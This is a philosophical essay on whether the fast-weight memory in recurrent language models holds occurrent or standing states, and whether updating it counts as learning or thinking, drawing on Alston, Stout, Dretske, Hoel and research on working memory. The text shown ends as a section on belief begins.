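Gilbert Ryle's *The Concept of Mind* (1949) made the contrast between dispositions and occurrences central to philosophy of mind, as Alston (1971) recounts in *Dispositions and Occurrences*. To call a glass brittle is to say that it would break if something struck it, not that it is breaking. Ryle treated belief as a disposition too. In Alston's example, a man believes that his boss is coming to dinner. If he wants to please his boss, knows that the boss likes Scotch and knows that he has none himself, he will buy some. Ryle argued that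 since states like this are not happenings, they are not private inner happenings.

Some of Ryle's critics replied that attention and pleasure do involve something going on inside a person, so Ryle was wrong to explain them as dispositions. Alston noticed that both sides assumed nothing can be both a disposition and an occurrence. He thought this assumption confused our concept of a thing with the thing itself. People could know electric current only as whatever comes down a wire and shocks them, and it could still be a stream of particles. Similarly, a concept might cover only what a person would do in various situations, while the state that makes it true of the person is something going on in the brain.

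Alston's argument depends on how one counts states. If a man believes that a plane leaves for Paris at 11:30, countless conditional statements are true of him. For example, he would try to board the plane if he wanted above all to go to Paris and thought it was his only way there, and he would try to sabotage it if he wanted above all to stop every flight to Paris. Alston thought it absurd that the man would have a separate state for each of these statements. He proposed counting two states as different only if they make different contributions to a thing's causal interactions. A window's tendency to shatter is then the same state as the crystal structure that makes it shatter. He claimed that this way of counting is reasonable, but not that it is better than every alternative.

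The principle works well for a fast-weight matrix. "The memory holds 5 at (1, 0)" is a conditional statement, meaning that the memory would return 5 if queried with (1, 0). One matrix makes a statement like this true for every possible query, but these infinitely many statements all describe a single array of numbers. The association at one key can still count as a separate state, because an engineer could change it without changing the answer for any orthogonal key. A head with 128-dimensional keys therefore has at most 128 fully independent states of this kind, however many queries it can answer.

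If a state can't be both a disposition and a manifestation, the matrix is a standing state during writes, during reads and between tokens, and only the value it returns is occurrent. This agrees with Chalmers's mapping, since the stored weights are standing and the retrieved activation is occurrent.

The write complicates this result. Training has given the slow weights a disposition to store arrival times when the model reads them, and storing 7:15 manifests that disposition. The stored association is therefore arguably a manifestation as well as a disposition. Alston can accept this, but anyone who treats the two as mutually exclusive has to explain why the association is not both.

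Alston also described ways in which a disposition can be an occurrence. It can be short-lived. People call a flash of light an occurrence because it is soon over, even though it may be steady while it lasts. A longer process can also consist of dispositions that come and go. A man concentrating on building a bookcase is ready at one moment to steady a slipping board and at another to correct the angle of his hammer.

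A delta-rule memory resembles the man with the bookcase. As the model reads the messages about the train, the memory gains a disposition to return 6:40, then loses it and gains one to return 7:15. Reading is therefore a process, although the matrix at each step is a disposition. The comparison with a flash of light is less helpful, because the same association may last for ten tokens or, if an operator saves the state, for ten months. It would be strange if saving the state determined whether the association had been occurrent.

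### One state that can be dormant or active

In *Dormant and active emotional states*, Stout (2022) argues that a state does not become a different state when it becomes active. His main example is a father who is angry with his son for crashing the car. The father is still angry while he calmly feeds the cat, and later he jumps up and down on his hat. Most philosophers of emotion would say that the father's calm anger is a disposition to get into another state, actual anger. Stout compares the father to a copper wire, which conducts electricity when someone applies a voltage. The wire has the same conductivity whether or not current is flowing. Likewise, on Stout's view, when the father jumps on his hat, he is showing the same anger he had while feeding the cat.

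A difference in feeling doesn't show that there are two states either, since one state could feel like nothing while dormant and like something once active. Stout grants that people who think conscious states essentially have a felt quality will disagree.

Stout extends the view to beliefs, which changes how to describe retrieval from a memory. Alvin Goldman held that standing beliefs can affect action only by being manifested in occurrent ones. On his account, the arrival time retrieved from a fast-weight layer would be a second, occurrent state, and the stored state could have effects only through it. On Stout's view, there is one stored association, and retrieving the time is part of its manifestation. The association is dormant while the model processes text about onions and becomes active when a query matches its key.

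An active state may have no visible effect. Stout describes a car with its engine racing and its wheels skidding against a brick wall. The engine's power to drive the car at 100 miles per hour is active, but the wall prevents it from showing. Something similar can happen in a matrix memory that stores 5 under the key (1, 0) and −5 under the key (0, 1). A query halfway between the keys, at about (0.71, 0.71), gets about 3.5 from one association and −3.5 from the other, so the memory returns zero. The hybrid models that Kale and colleagues tested may show the same thing on a larger scale, since attention usually outweighed the recurrent memory in determining the models' answers.

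Asking what a memory would return can also be misleading. Stout discusses an imaginary device that removes a wire's conductivity whenever someone applies a voltage. The wire is conductive until it is tested. A token can have the same effect on an association in a delta-rule layer, because the layer writes before it reads. Suppose the matrix is (5, 10), and a token has the key and query (1, 0), the value 0, and a write strength of 1. The write changes the matrix to (0, 10), and the layer outputs 0. The memory held the 5 until then, and the lookup at the start of the write retrieved it, but the token's output doesn't show this.

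The same order of operations lets a layer store a value and return it within a single token, so an association need not spend any time dormant. Stout makes this point about fear. A walker is terrified as soon as a dog leaps out, with no earlier dormant fear to activate. Stout compares this to closing a switch, which gives a circuit the ability to carry a current and lights the bulb at the same moment.

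Stout also distinguishes being angry from being easily angered. An irascible man may not be angry with anyone. Slow weights are roughly like his irascibility, in that they dispose a model to store information in its fast weights. Before a conversation starts, a model may be disposed to store any arrival time it reads, but it hasn't stored one. So a model's ability to learn a fact quickly is no reason to say it already has that fact, even in a dormant form.

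### Change inside the state

Bartlett proposes that occurrent states are active states. According to Stout, Bartlett counts a thing as active when some of its salient properties are changing, and then concludes that occurrent states are processes. Stout objects to this conclusion. The father is undergoing a process when he jumps on his hat, but it doesn't follow that his anger is the jumping.

A write changes the matrix, but a read does not. If occurrence requires internal change, the matrix is occurrent during a write and standing during a read. This is backwards for the train example, because the arrival time would be standing while the model uses it to answer the question. Bartlett could count the multiplication as part of the process, but most of that activity happens outside the matrix.

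The results for single associations are stranger. If the recipe's keys overlap with the key for the train, reading the recipe changes the stored arrival time, which would make the time occurrent while the model reads about soup. If the model reads "7:15" again and the memory already returns exactly the right value, there is no error to correct. The memory doesn't change, so the time would stay standing even though the text is mentioning it.

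A suitable definition of "salient" might avoid these results, but it would have to exclude many small changes. With a decay gate of 0.999, every association shrinks by a tenth of a percent at every token. Even an idle matrix changes physically, because most computer memory stores each bit as an electric charge that leaks away and has to be restored many times a second. Alston's paper contains a sensible way to handle this case. If a thing has the same disposition throughout a series of changes, the basis of the disposition is whatever the stages have in common. Here, the stages share a charge strong enough for the computer to read, so the leaking and recharging can be ignored.

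In *Functionalism and the Problem of Occurrent States* (2017), Bartlett argues that his view is a problem for functionalism, the theory that what makes something a mental state is its causal role. Functionalists usually describe these roles abstractly, and he thinks a state defined this way can't be a process. If he is right, two computers could run the same memory, one with a matrix and the other with a list of keys and corrected values, and differ in which states are occurrent. This contradicts the argument from redescription's premise that the choice between two equivalent sets of equations can't make that difference. Someone who accepts Bartlett's view has to look at the physical process before deciding whether the state is occurrent or standing.

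Steward doubts that a state can be occurrent, because states obtain over a period, while events and processes happen or unfold. She is responding to Matthew Soteriou, who argued in 2013 that some mental states exist only because something is happening. For example, someone is in pain only as long as a sensation seems to be occurring somewhere in their body. A fast-weight matrix is never occurrent in Soteriou's sense, because it persists when all processing stops.

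Steward explains one of the puzzles that led Soteriou to his view. Someone is staring at an object when it suddenly vanishes. At every instant before it vanishes they see the object, and at every instant after they see that it has gone. It is hard to find an instant at which they see it disappear, so seeing the disappearance seems to take a stretch of time. The delta rule's correction is similar. The matrix holds 6:40 before the write and 7:15 after it, but neither matrix contains the change from one to the other. On Steward's view, it would be natural to call the matrix a state throughout and to say that only the writing and reading occur. That seems right, but it leaves open which stored items are in use at a given moment, which is usually what people want to know when they ask whether a belief is occurrent.

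### Engagement with other states

A rival to Bartlett's account defines occurrence by activity outside the state. On this view, a mental state is occurrent when it is functionally engaged, meaning causally interacting with other mental states or with the lower-level states that carry inputs and outputs. A standing state has a causal role that it isn't currently playing. One advantage of this view is that functionalists can accept it, since it defines occurrence by causal roles. Another is that it separates what a mind is doing from how it is made up, as the distinction between occurrent and standing states was meant to do.

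On this account, the whole matrix is occurrent when the model writes to it or reads from it, because it interacts with the current token's key, value and query. It is a standing state between tokens. The matrix is therefore occurrent at every word of the recipe.

The arrival time shouldn't be counted as occurrent at every word too. By that standard, the slow weights would also be occurrent whenever the model runs, including those that link the Eiffel Tower to Paris. O'Brien and Opie point out that all of a network's weights are always in use, so nothing it has stored would count as standing while it is running. People don't ascribe beliefs this way either. A sleeping person's brain is active all night, but that doesn't make the belief that Paris is the capital of France occurrent.

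The single association is therefore the better unit. It is engaged when a query or a write overlaps with its key, since a write also looks up what is stored before changing it. But overlap comes in degrees. If an unrelated query typically retrieves 9% of a stored value, then on a strict reading nearly every association is occurrent at nearly every token, and the distinction between occurrent and standing is lost again. A threshold would restore it, for instance by counting an association as occurrent only if removing it would noticeably change the model's next prediction. Any particular threshold is somewhat arbitrary, but that may be true of people as well, since a belief can influence someone's thinking without quite coming to mind.

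The table lists the verdicts for a delta-rule layer with no decay gate, assuming the model isn't conscious. The last column is about a single association at a token whose key and query are both orthogonal to the association's key.

| Account of occurrence | Matrix during a write | Matrix during a read | Matrix between tokens | Association at an unrelated token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Being conscious | Standing | Standing | Standing | Standing |
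| Manifesting a disposition | Standing | Standing | Standing | Standing |
| Changing internally | Occurrent | Standing | Standing | Standing |
| Engaging with other states | Occurrent | Occurrent | Standing | Standing |
| Stout's dormant and active states | Active | Active | Dormant | Dormant |

Stout's view and the engagement account agree on when something is active in this table, but they can differ elsewhere. For example, an additive memory such as Mamba2's writes to its matrix without looking anything up. The matrix is engaged because the write interacts with it, but on Stout's view the stored associations stay dormant because the write retrieves none of them.

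These two accounts give the most useful description of the train example when applied to single associations. The arrival time is inactive through most of the recipe and active when the question about the station comes up. It becomes standing, or dormant, within a few tokens of being stored, so Chalmers's mapping correctly groups it with the weights. But it is standing because no query is using it, and an unused item in a conventional state vector would be standing for the same reason.

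### Working memory without continuous firing

It may seem odd to call a fast-weight memory standing when the system stored it a moment ago and is about to use it. People hold information for a few seconds in working memory, which, according to prominent theories, requires keeping that information consciously in mind. Many models also identify working memory with neurons that keep firing. If these accounts were complete, the natural human counterpart of a fast-weight memory would be an occurrent state.

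Some neuroscientists have instead proposed an "activity-silent" form of working memory. When a group of neurons fires, the synapses connecting them can change for a short time. In one version, calcium left over from the firing makes these synapses transmit more strongly. The neurons can then stop firing, and for a few seconds a suitable signal will set off that group more easily than others. During the gap, the altered synapses hold the information, much as the fast weights hold the arrival time during the recipe.

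In *A theory of working memory without consciousness or sustained activity*, Trübutschek, Marti and colleagues (2017) looked for such a memory in people who had not consciously seen what they were remembering. A square flashed in one of 20 positions, followed by a mask that made it hard to see. After a delay of 2.5 to 4 seconds, participants had to pick the square's position, guessing if necessary, and rate how visible it had been. A fifth of trials had no square, and half of all trials had a clearly visible distractor during the delay. The researchers recorded the magnetic fields produced by brain activity throughout.

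Participants chose the square's exact position 69.1% of the time when they had seen it at least faintly and 22.4% of the time when they reported not seeing it at all, compared with 5% by chance. Accuracy for unseen squares was 21.1% after the full four seconds, and the distractor had no detectable effect.

These results alone don't show an unconscious memory, because participants might have glimpsed the square and wrongly reported that they hadn't, or guessed a position immediately and consciously remembered the guess. In either case, their brain activity during the delay should have resembled that on trials where they saw the square. On those trials, power in the alpha and beta frequency bands stayed low over the frontal cortex, and a classifier could work out the square's position from sensors towards the back of the head. On the unseen trials, such activity disappeared. Trübutschek and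 colleagues conclude that the position survived without sustained firing. In their simulations, slowly fading synaptic changes let groups of neurons go dormant and still supply the answer better than chance several seconds later.

How much this shows depends partly on how often participants remembered anything on the unseen trials. If they either knew the exact position or guessed at random, a score of 22.4% means they knew it about 18% of the time. An average over all unseen trials could easily hide a signal that weak. The trials with correct answers are more informative, because about four in five of those answers would come from memory rather than luck. But sensors outside the head pick up the combined activity of many neurons, so they could miss a few cells that kept firing. The recordings are good evidence against the kind of sustained activity that accompanies conscious memory, but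 weaker evidence that no neuron was carrying the information.

On trials where people saw the square, activity carrying its position continued during the delay, which partly supports the older view. But this activity changed over time, as brain patterns linked to seeing the square carried over into roughly the first second of the delay and other patterns followed. It is therefore possible that only conscious working memory relies on continuing activity.

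A second experiment, with 21 participants and no brain recordings, tested whether the unconscious memory was separate from the conscious one. Participants also had to remember either one digit or five. They chose the exact location of unseen squares 25.6% of the time. Remembering five digits rather than one made their answers less precise for unseen squares but not for seen ones, so the two kinds of memory seem to interact. A four-second delay did not detectably change the precision of answers for unseen squares.

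### How far the parallel goes

The experiment gives some support to distinguishing recent information from active information. If Trübutschek and colleagues are right, a human brain can acquire information, hold it in changed connections while the relevant neurons are quiet, and use it a few seconds later. On the engagement account, the position of the square is standing during the delay and occurrent when it guides the answer. Recency is therefore a poor reason to call an arrival time occurrent when a model has just written it into its fast weights.

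The case also counts against the account that equates occurrent states with conscious ones. When an unseen square's position affects someone's choice, information about that position is active in their mind, whether or not they are aware of it.

The mechanisms of the two memories are less alike. Temporarily strengthening synapses mainly makes existing groups of neurons easier to activate. A delta-rule write can link almost any key to almost any value, and it computes an error to determine how much to change. In this respect, the synaptic proposal is closer to von der Malsburg's early fast weights, which multiplied a slow connection strength by a temporary one.

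A quiet group of neurons may stay inactive until a signal reaches it, whereas the model multiplies its entire matrix by a query at every token. A single association that overlaps little with the current query is therefore dormant in a similar way, but the matrix as a whole is not. The synaptic changes also fade with time, while fast weights fade only as the model processes tokens and can be stored on disk indefinitely.

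Perhaps the most important limit is that a stored item can evidently be standing in one sense, inactive but available to guide a response, without being a standing belief. The participants said they had seen nothing, and most of their answers about unseen squares were wrong. It would be a stretch to say they believed the square was in a particular place, even on trials when their brains had kept its position and used it.

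## Whether updating the state is learning or thinking

When a delta-rule layer processes "the train will now arrive at 7:15", its matrix changes, and the change can affect what the model writes later. Engineers often call this learning at test time. But the slow weights don't change, so "thinking" might be the better word, since the model is using abilities it already has to work out what a text implies. The answer depends partly on how learning is defined, which researchers don't agree on. Lövdén, Hansson and Voits (2026), in *Learning*, cite a list of more than 50 definitions from psychology, neuroscience, behavioural ecology and computer science.

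### Learning as changed behaviour

Some psychologists define learning by its effects. De Houwer and Hughes (2023), in *Learning in Individual Organisms, Genes, Machines, and Groups*, count a change in how a system responds to a stimulus as learning if regularities in the system's environment caused the change. Their definition doesn't mention storage because, as De Houwer explains in the Association for Psychological Science's *A Broader Definition of Learning Could Help Stimulate Interdisciplinary Research*, different systems probably store information in different ways, which makes storage a poor basis for comparing them.

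A regularity here is anything more than one stimulus at one moment, so jumping at a single loud bang is not learning. A repeated stimulus is a regularity, and so is a single pairing of two stimuli. One sentence that pairs a train with a time therefore counts as a regularity.

An experimenter can test for learning in this sense by varying the regularity, keeping everything else the same, and seeing whether the response changes. For the train, this could mean giving a model two texts that differ only in the arrival time and asking the same question about each. If the answers differ accordingly, the model has learned the arrival time. The test doesn't depend on what happens inside the model, so a transformer with frozen weights can pass it as easily as DeltaNet can. On this definition, in-context learning is learning, and fast weights have no special status.

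Whether an update counts as learning can depend on whether the system is a single layer or the whole model. Lövdén and colleagues point out that a system can contain subsystems, and that information from one may be the environmental input of another. For a delta-rule layer, the environment is the rest of the network, the stimulus is a query, and the response is the vector it returns. If the layer returns 0 for a query before a write and 5 after it, the layer has learned. A whole model can also learn something that its recurrent layers didn't. When Afendulev and colleagues combined two kinds of memory in Qwen3.5-4B, the dictionary values in its answers came from attention, and only the choice of language came from the recurrent state.

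The definition is broad in other ways too. If the soup recipe's keys overlap with the train's, reading about onions changes the arrival time the layer returns for the train. This counts as learning because pairings in the text caused the change, even though the change only makes the arrival time wrong. The gradient steps in Saka's experiments also count because they improved the models' predictions, even though the models couldn't retrieve the facts they had read.

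The functional definition is harder to apply when a model stores the arrival time but nobody ever asks about it. Similarly, rats that explore a maze without food can seem to learn nothing until food appears, and then they find it quickly. A defender of the definition can wait for the behaviour and then trace it back to the earlier experience. Lövdén and colleagues think this mistakes the evidence of learning for learning itself. They define learning as a system's processing of information from its environment, where the processing changes the system in a way that alters its potential behaviour and its reactions to that information.

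Storing 7:15 immediately changes the model's potential behaviour if some later text could retrieve it. The second part of the definition concerns repetition. Lövdén and colleagues give the example of someone who hears that Paris is the capital of France and reacts differently on hearing it again. A delta-rule memory with β = 1 also responds differently to repetition, because it has nothing left to correct if the same key and value follow immediately.

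### How long a change has to last

Many definitions also require the change to last. Lövdén and colleagues quote one from 2009 that includes the phrase "a relatively enduring change in a person or persons". This requirement excludes tiredness and other passing conditions, but it doesn't specify how long the change must last.

A Venus flytrap usually closes when something touches its trigger hairs twice within about 20 seconds. The first touch changes the plant, but the change soon disappears. Two people could agree on every fact about the plant and still disagree about whether the change was "relatively enduring".

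Fast weights raise the same difficulty, because a stored value's half-life can be anything from a few tokens to thousands, with no natural point at which to start calling a change to the state learning. Each head in a Gated DeltaNet layer has its own gate, so the message about the train may leave one change that fades before the sentence ends and another that lasts for chapters.

People can learn things that they later lose, so the usual reset between conversations does not rule out learning, though it looks like a stronger objection. *ATLAS* prefers the term "memorization" partly because clearing the memory erases what the model stored. But a hotel guest who forgets his room number a week after checking out did learn it, and so did a man who learned his neighbour's name an hour before he died.

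Whether a reset is like forgetting or like dying depends on what counts as the learner. A user who says "it has learned my sister's name" means the running copy of the model, which exists for a single conversation, and some of its changes last as long as it does. An engineer who says that the model learned nothing from the chat means the slow weights, which serve thousands of conversations and haven't changed at all.

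### Triggering and structuring causes

The philosopher Fred Dretske's distinction between triggering and structuring causes suggests a criterion that doesn't depend on duration. In an example from *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior* (Dretske, 2004), moving a computer mouse is the triggering cause of the cursor's movement. The hardware and programming are structuring causes, because they explain why moving the mouse moves the cursor.

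Ludwig (1993), in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior*, defines a structuring cause more exactly as one that brings about an effect by bringing about a background condition that the trigger needs in order to have that effect. In his example, a thermostat turns on the heater when the temperature in his house drops below 68 degrees. The drop is the trigger, and the structuring cause is whatever a person did to connect the thermostat to the heater rather than to the washing machine.

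Learning can give an internal state its effect on behavior, much as a person does by connecting a thermostat. *Prospects for Animal Models of Mental Representation* (Lockery and Stich, 1989) describes Dretske's example of a rat that gets food for pressing a lever while a light is on. Some state of the rat's brain already indicates that the light is on before training, but that state makes the rat press the lever only after training. The light triggers each press, and the history of rewards explains why the light has that effect.

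This suggests that an input teaches the model something if it is a structuring cause of later behaviour, and that otherwise the model just responds to it. By this standard, the message about the train teaches the model something, because the later question triggers the answer, but the message is the reason the question leads to "7:15" instead of "6:40".

However, the message is also a trigger. Ludwig notes that a structuring cause triggers the condition it sets up, so whether a cause is structuring or triggering always depends on the effect in question.

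| Effect | Triggering cause | Structuring causes |
|---|---|---|
| The layer writes 7:15 to its state | Reading the message | Training |
| The model answers "7:15" | Reading the question | The message, and training |

The distinction is sharp once we specify the effect, but it doesn't separate weights from activations. In a transformer, the message produces keys and values that make the later question lead to the answer "7:15", so the message is a structuring cause there too.

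Dretske also required more of learning than a change in structure. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, sets out three conditions. Some internal state must correlate with a feature of the environment, the system must learn to produce a certain output in that state, and this learning must happen partly because of the correlation. Butlin's example is a bird that learns to eat red pellets. It links a state of its visual system to pecking because that state occurs when red pellets are in view and the pellets taste good.

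Butlin argues that AlexNet, an image classifier, also meets the conditions. In training, it outputs probabilities for 1,000 labels, and gradient descent then adjusts its weights based on the correct label. Because a certain pattern of activations correlates with pictures of pandas, training leads that pattern to cause the output "panda".

The inner loop of a delta-rule layer partly fits this description. The key for "train" correlates with text about the train, and the layer comes to return the arrival time for a matching query. But the delta rule's target is a value that the model computed, whereas the bird's link depends on how the pellets taste and AlexNet's depends on labels that people supplied. The write is also the same size whether or not it will ever be useful. TTT-E2E is closer to Dretske's examples because its target is the next token, which comes from outside the model when the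 text is someone else's.

Lockery and Stich think that Dretske's account can also cover classical conditioning, in which the reward doesn't depend on what the animal does. A dog hears a bell and gets meat powder whether or not it responds. The dog is a better comparison for the delta rule than the rat, because the layer also links two things that occur together without trying out actions. Butlin thinks a system becomes an agent only if its learning takes into account how its outputs affect later inputs and rewards. The delta rule doesn't do this, so even if the inner loop is learning, it isn't the kind of learning that would give the model goals.

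Ludwig objects to Dretske's larger theory, in which structuring causes explain how people's reasons produce their actions. He imagines someone who has existed for only five minutes. We could still explain that person's actions by citing reasons, although the person has almost no learning history. This may well be a problem for a theory of reasons, but a criterion of learning should allow such cases. Suppose an engineer types the right numbers into the fast-weight matrix, and the model then answers "7:15" without having read the message. It would behave exactly like a model that had read the message, but it would not have learned the time from it.

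### Hoel's argument from static systems

In *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness*, Hoel (2026) draws on learning to argue that current language models are not conscious, and that consciousness in humans is probably tied to continual learning.

Hoel starts with how scientists test a theory of consciousness: they use it to predict a system's experience from its internal workings, then compare the prediction with what they infer from the system's reports and behaviour. Suppose they replace the system with another that has different workings but gives the same output for every input. If the theory now predicts a different experience, it conflicts with the behavioural evidence, which hasn't changed. If the theory's predictions can never differ from what scientists infer from behaviour, no experiment could refute it, and Hoel calls it trivial.

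In principle, language models are easy to replace in this way. A wide enough network with a single hidden layer can approximate the same outputs, and a lookup table can list every possible input with its output. A theory that counts the language model as conscious but not the table fails the replacement test, and Hoel thinks any theory that counts the table as conscious is trivial. He concludes that no acceptable theory makes the language model conscious.

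An argument like this could also count against the claim that humans are conscious, and Hoel uses learning to avoid that conclusion. He calls a system static if it cannot produce different outputs when given inputs with the same content at different times. The definition ignores randomness and internal changes that the inputs didn't cause. A lookup table is static and a person is not, so a test for learning can distinguish them.

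A non-learning replacement for a person would need extra help, in one of two forms. The first is a table that receives the current input and all earlier ones, but Hoel says this changes the kind of input the system gets. The second is a series of tables that someone keeps rebuilding by watching the original person learn, but that series can't replace the person in an experiment of its own.

Hoel also argues that a theory based on learning need not be trivial, because two systems can behave identically for now while one of them has learned something that will affect its behavior only later. But the learning has to continue for as long as the theory counts the system as conscious. If the learning stopped for a while, a static system could replace the original during that time.

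He classes in-context learning as external memory. The conversation sits outside the model, which receives all of it again with each new prompt, and the same input and history always give the same output probabilities. (He refers at this point to the series of tables, but his description fits the table with a history.)

### One token or a whole conversation

A recurrent model doesn't need to receive the conversation again. Let *U* be the rule that updates the state and *R* the rule that produces the output:

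$$S_t = U(S_{t-1}, x_t) \qquad\qquad y_t = R(S_t, x_t)$$

If the input is a single token, *x*, the model isn't static. The token "train" can produce one output before the correction and another after it, because earlier inputs have changed *S*. But each state can be replaced by the formula that produced it, all the way back to a fixed starting state. The output is then a fixed function of the whole text:

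$$y_t = H(x_1, x_2, \ldots, x_t)$$

Hoel's definition doesn't specify whether the input is the whole conversation. If it is, the model is static, and its state is "input plus history" again.

The same ambiguity affects transformers. Hoel's description fits a model that rereads the whole conversation for every reply. In practice, a server can store the keys and values of earlier tokens so that the model processes only the new tokens. Such a transformer isn't static from token to token either, because each token adds to the stored keys and values.

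| System | Input is one token | Input is one conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup table with no history | Static | Static |
| Transformer with stored keys and values | Not static | Static |
| Delta-rule model, reset between conversations | Not static | Static |
| Delta-rule model, state carried between conversations | Not static | Not static |
| Person | Not static | Not static |

Carrying the state between conversations makes a difference in the last column, since Monday's conversation can change the response to the same words on Tuesday. Treating all the conversations as one long input could still make the model count as static, but the same argument would make people static too if their behaviour depends only on their starting condition and what has happened to them since. Hoel rejects this argument for people because they don't receive their whole history again with each new input. A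 recurrent model doesn't either, so by his reasoning its carried state is not external memory.

Even a lamp with a push button is not static under this definition, because the same press turns it on the first time and off the second. Hoel treats continual learning as necessary but not sufficient for consciousness. He cites Titans as an attempt to add continual learning to language models, and warns that attaching a small learning module to one would not necessarily make it conscious of its conversations.

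"Small module" does not obviously describe Qwen3.5-4B, in which 24 of 32 layers have fast weights, although the slow weights that contain most of its abilities never change during use. Hoel's requirement that there be no gaps in learning may be harder for these models to meet. TTT-E2E changes its weights only once every 1,000 tokens. A delta-rule layer without decay does not change when its input is already stored exactly, so if consciousness required weights to change at every moment, a model with such layers could lose consciousness while processing a familiar sentence.

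### Objections to Hoel's argument

Hoel assumes that systems with the same outputs provide the same evidence of consciousness. But a scientist who opened a machine and found a lookup table would have good reason to distrust its reports, so they wouldn't count against a theory that disagreed with them. Hoel considers a version of this reply, which is to test theories only in humans and ignore substitutes with the same outputs. He answers that a language model's behaviour would then be no evidence of consciousness either. That is a good answer to someone who relies on what chatbots report about themselves, but not to someone who tests a theory in humans and then looks for the same mechanism in a model.

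The step from "no testable theory" to "not conscious" also needs the premise that some informative theory of consciousness is true. Hoel states this assumption and says that without it, his result is only that no such theory is available for language models.

The most serious problem is that learning systems can be replaced too. A delta-rule memory gives the same outputs whether it runs as a matrix or as a list of keys and corrected values. The two versions also learn the same things, including things that haven't yet affected their behaviour. A theory that ties consciousness to changing weights would make different predictions for the two, so it fails by Hoel's standard. A theory that looks only at how the outputs change with experience treats them alike, but it seems trivial. Hoel says he has ruled out only static replacements, so it remains unproven that a theory based on learning escapes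 his dilemma.

People with severe anterograde amnesia are another difficult case, because they are plainly conscious but form few lasting memories. Hoel could reply that brief changes are enough, but then he couldn't dismiss the changes in a recurrent state for being brief.

### Updating as inference within a fixed model

The case for calling the update "thinking" starts from the fact that a model can adapt to a text without changing anything it learned in training. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) gave an early and exact version of this idea in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*.

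Their example is a prompt that reads "Albert Einstein was German", then "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", then "Marie Curie was". GPT-3 gave "Polish" the highest probability. In their explanation, each training document has a hidden concept, such as the usual pattern of a short biography, that governs which words follow which. To predict such documents well, a model has to work out the concept from the words so far. It can do the same with a prompt. For a finite set of concepts, θ, the ideal prediction is

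$$p(y \mid \text{prompt}) = \sum_\theta p(y \mid \theta, \text{prompt})\; p(\theta \mid \text{prompt})$$

The model weights each concept's prediction by the concept's probability given the prompt. Suppose there are two equally probable concepts at the start, "give the nationality" and "give the occupation". If each example is four times as likely under the first, then after three examples the odds are 64 to 1 in favor of nationality, which is a probability of 98.5%.

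Real prompts differ from ordinary text because they string together unrelated examples. "Mahatma Gandhi" rarely comes straight after "German" in a biography, for instance. Xie and colleagues proved that the ideal predictor still finds the right concept, as long as each example provides more information about the concept than this mismatch obscures. They also trained small transformers and LSTMs, a type of recurrent network with a state vector, on artificial data with hidden concepts. Both learned from examples in the prompt. Larger models did this better than smaller ones even when their training loss was the same, which the theory doesn't explain.

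On this account, training provides the concepts and their initial probabilities, and the prompt only changes which concepts are probable. Similarly, when a doctor listens to a patient's symptoms and diagnoses measles, the doctor's medical knowledge stays the same. Most people would call this thinking, but it would also be natural to say the doctor has learned that the patient has measles, so the two descriptions are compatible.

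Whether updating the state seems more like learning or thinking may depend on how many possibilities the update selects from. Choosing between nationality and occupation looks like recognising a familiar task. But a matrix memory can represent any linear map from keys to values, including maps that correspond to no text in its training data. Selecting one map from all of these is still inference in the mathematical sense, but it looks much more like learning something new.

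### One calculation with two names

The descriptions of updating the state as learning and as thinking coincide in recursive least squares. Described as learning, the algorithm fits a row of weights, *w*, to all the keys and values so far.

Now suppose that *w* is a hidden fact about the world. Each value is *w* · *k* plus random noise with a variance of 1, and before any data arrive, *w* has a normal distribution with mean zero and covariance *P*₀. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of every possible *w* after the data:

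$$-\log p(w \mid \text{data}) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i (v_i - w \cdot k_i)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\, w^\top P_0^{-1} w + \text{constant}$$

The first term is the squared error, and the second is the small penalty on large weights that recursive least squares also includes. The most probable *w* is therefore the one that least squares finds. Because the distribution is normal, it is also the average *w*. The matrix *P* that the method keeps is the covariance, which measures how uncertain each direction of *w* still is.

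For a single key of length 1, let the starting variance be 100. After the value 3, the estimate is 2.97 and the variance is 0.99. After the value 5, the estimate is 3.98 and the variance is 0.50. A machine-learning engineer would say that the weight has been learned from two examples. An engineer who tracks aircraft by radar would call the same procedure a Kalman filter and say that it has estimated a hidden quantity from two noisy measurements.

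The filter can also allow for a hidden quantity that changes. Older measurements then become less reliable, so the filter gives them less weight, which is the Bayesian counterpart of forgetting. For example, if the variance grows by 3 between the two measurements, the second estimate is about 4.6 instead of 3.98.

The delta rule fits the same scheme, but with an odd assumption. If the uncertainty is the same in every direction, with variance *p*, and the noise has variance σ², the filter's update for a key of length 1 is exactly a delta-rule write with

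$$\beta = \frac{p}{p + \sigma^2}$$

A small β therefore means that the model treats the token as unreliable evidence. An ideal filter's uncertainty about a key would fall after each write, so its next write to that key would be weaker. The delta rule doesn't track this uncertainty, so it matches an ideal filter only if each association becomes uncertain again as soon as the model has observed it. The decay gate also fits this interpretation, because it corresponds to expecting the hidden associations to shrink by a factor α between tokens.

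A β between 1 and 2 would require noise with negative variance, so the updates in memories that overshoot to track whether a count is odd or even are not this kind of inference. Titans measures its error before the decay and uses momentum and a deeper network, so its updates don't match this simple filter either.

For the updates that do fit, we can't tell from the arithmetic whether *w* is a parameter the model learns or a hidden variable it infers. Even Xie and colleagues' hidden concept is a parameter in one sense, since it sets the transition probabilities of the process that generates each document.

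### Where the criteria draw a line

How long a change lasts and how many possibilities the model chooses between are both matters of degree, so neither draws a sharp line between learning and thinking. The functional definition of learning does draw a sharp line, but it separates changes caused by regularities in the input from changes with other causes, such as a hardware fault. Changes to fast weights, state vectors and a transformer's stored keys and values can all count as learning under this definition.

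Dretske's distinction is also sharp once the effect is specified, and Hoel's is sharp once the input is specified. In the train example, the model reads the message before the question, so the natural choices are the later answer as the effect and a single token as the input. With these choices, updating the state counts as learning under both distinctions, but so does storing keys and values in a transformer.

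The fast weights, which the model can revise as it reads, also differ from the slow weights, which only ordinary training changes. This makes the two loops different in kind, though the difference is less clear in Hope.

A single update can therefore be both learning and thinking. Like the doctor, the model can learn a particular fact by inference, using abilities it acquired earlier. It learns the train's arrival time from the message because it learned during training how to use such messages.

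## What it would take for the state to hold a belief

A model can learn a train's arrival time from a message without believing that the train arrives then, just as a diary can store appointments without having beliefs. According to the conditions listed in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, beliefs typically lead people to act in ways that would satisfy their desires if the beliefs were true, and they serve as fixed points in reasoning. Someone who believes it is raining takes that for granted whenever rain is relevant.

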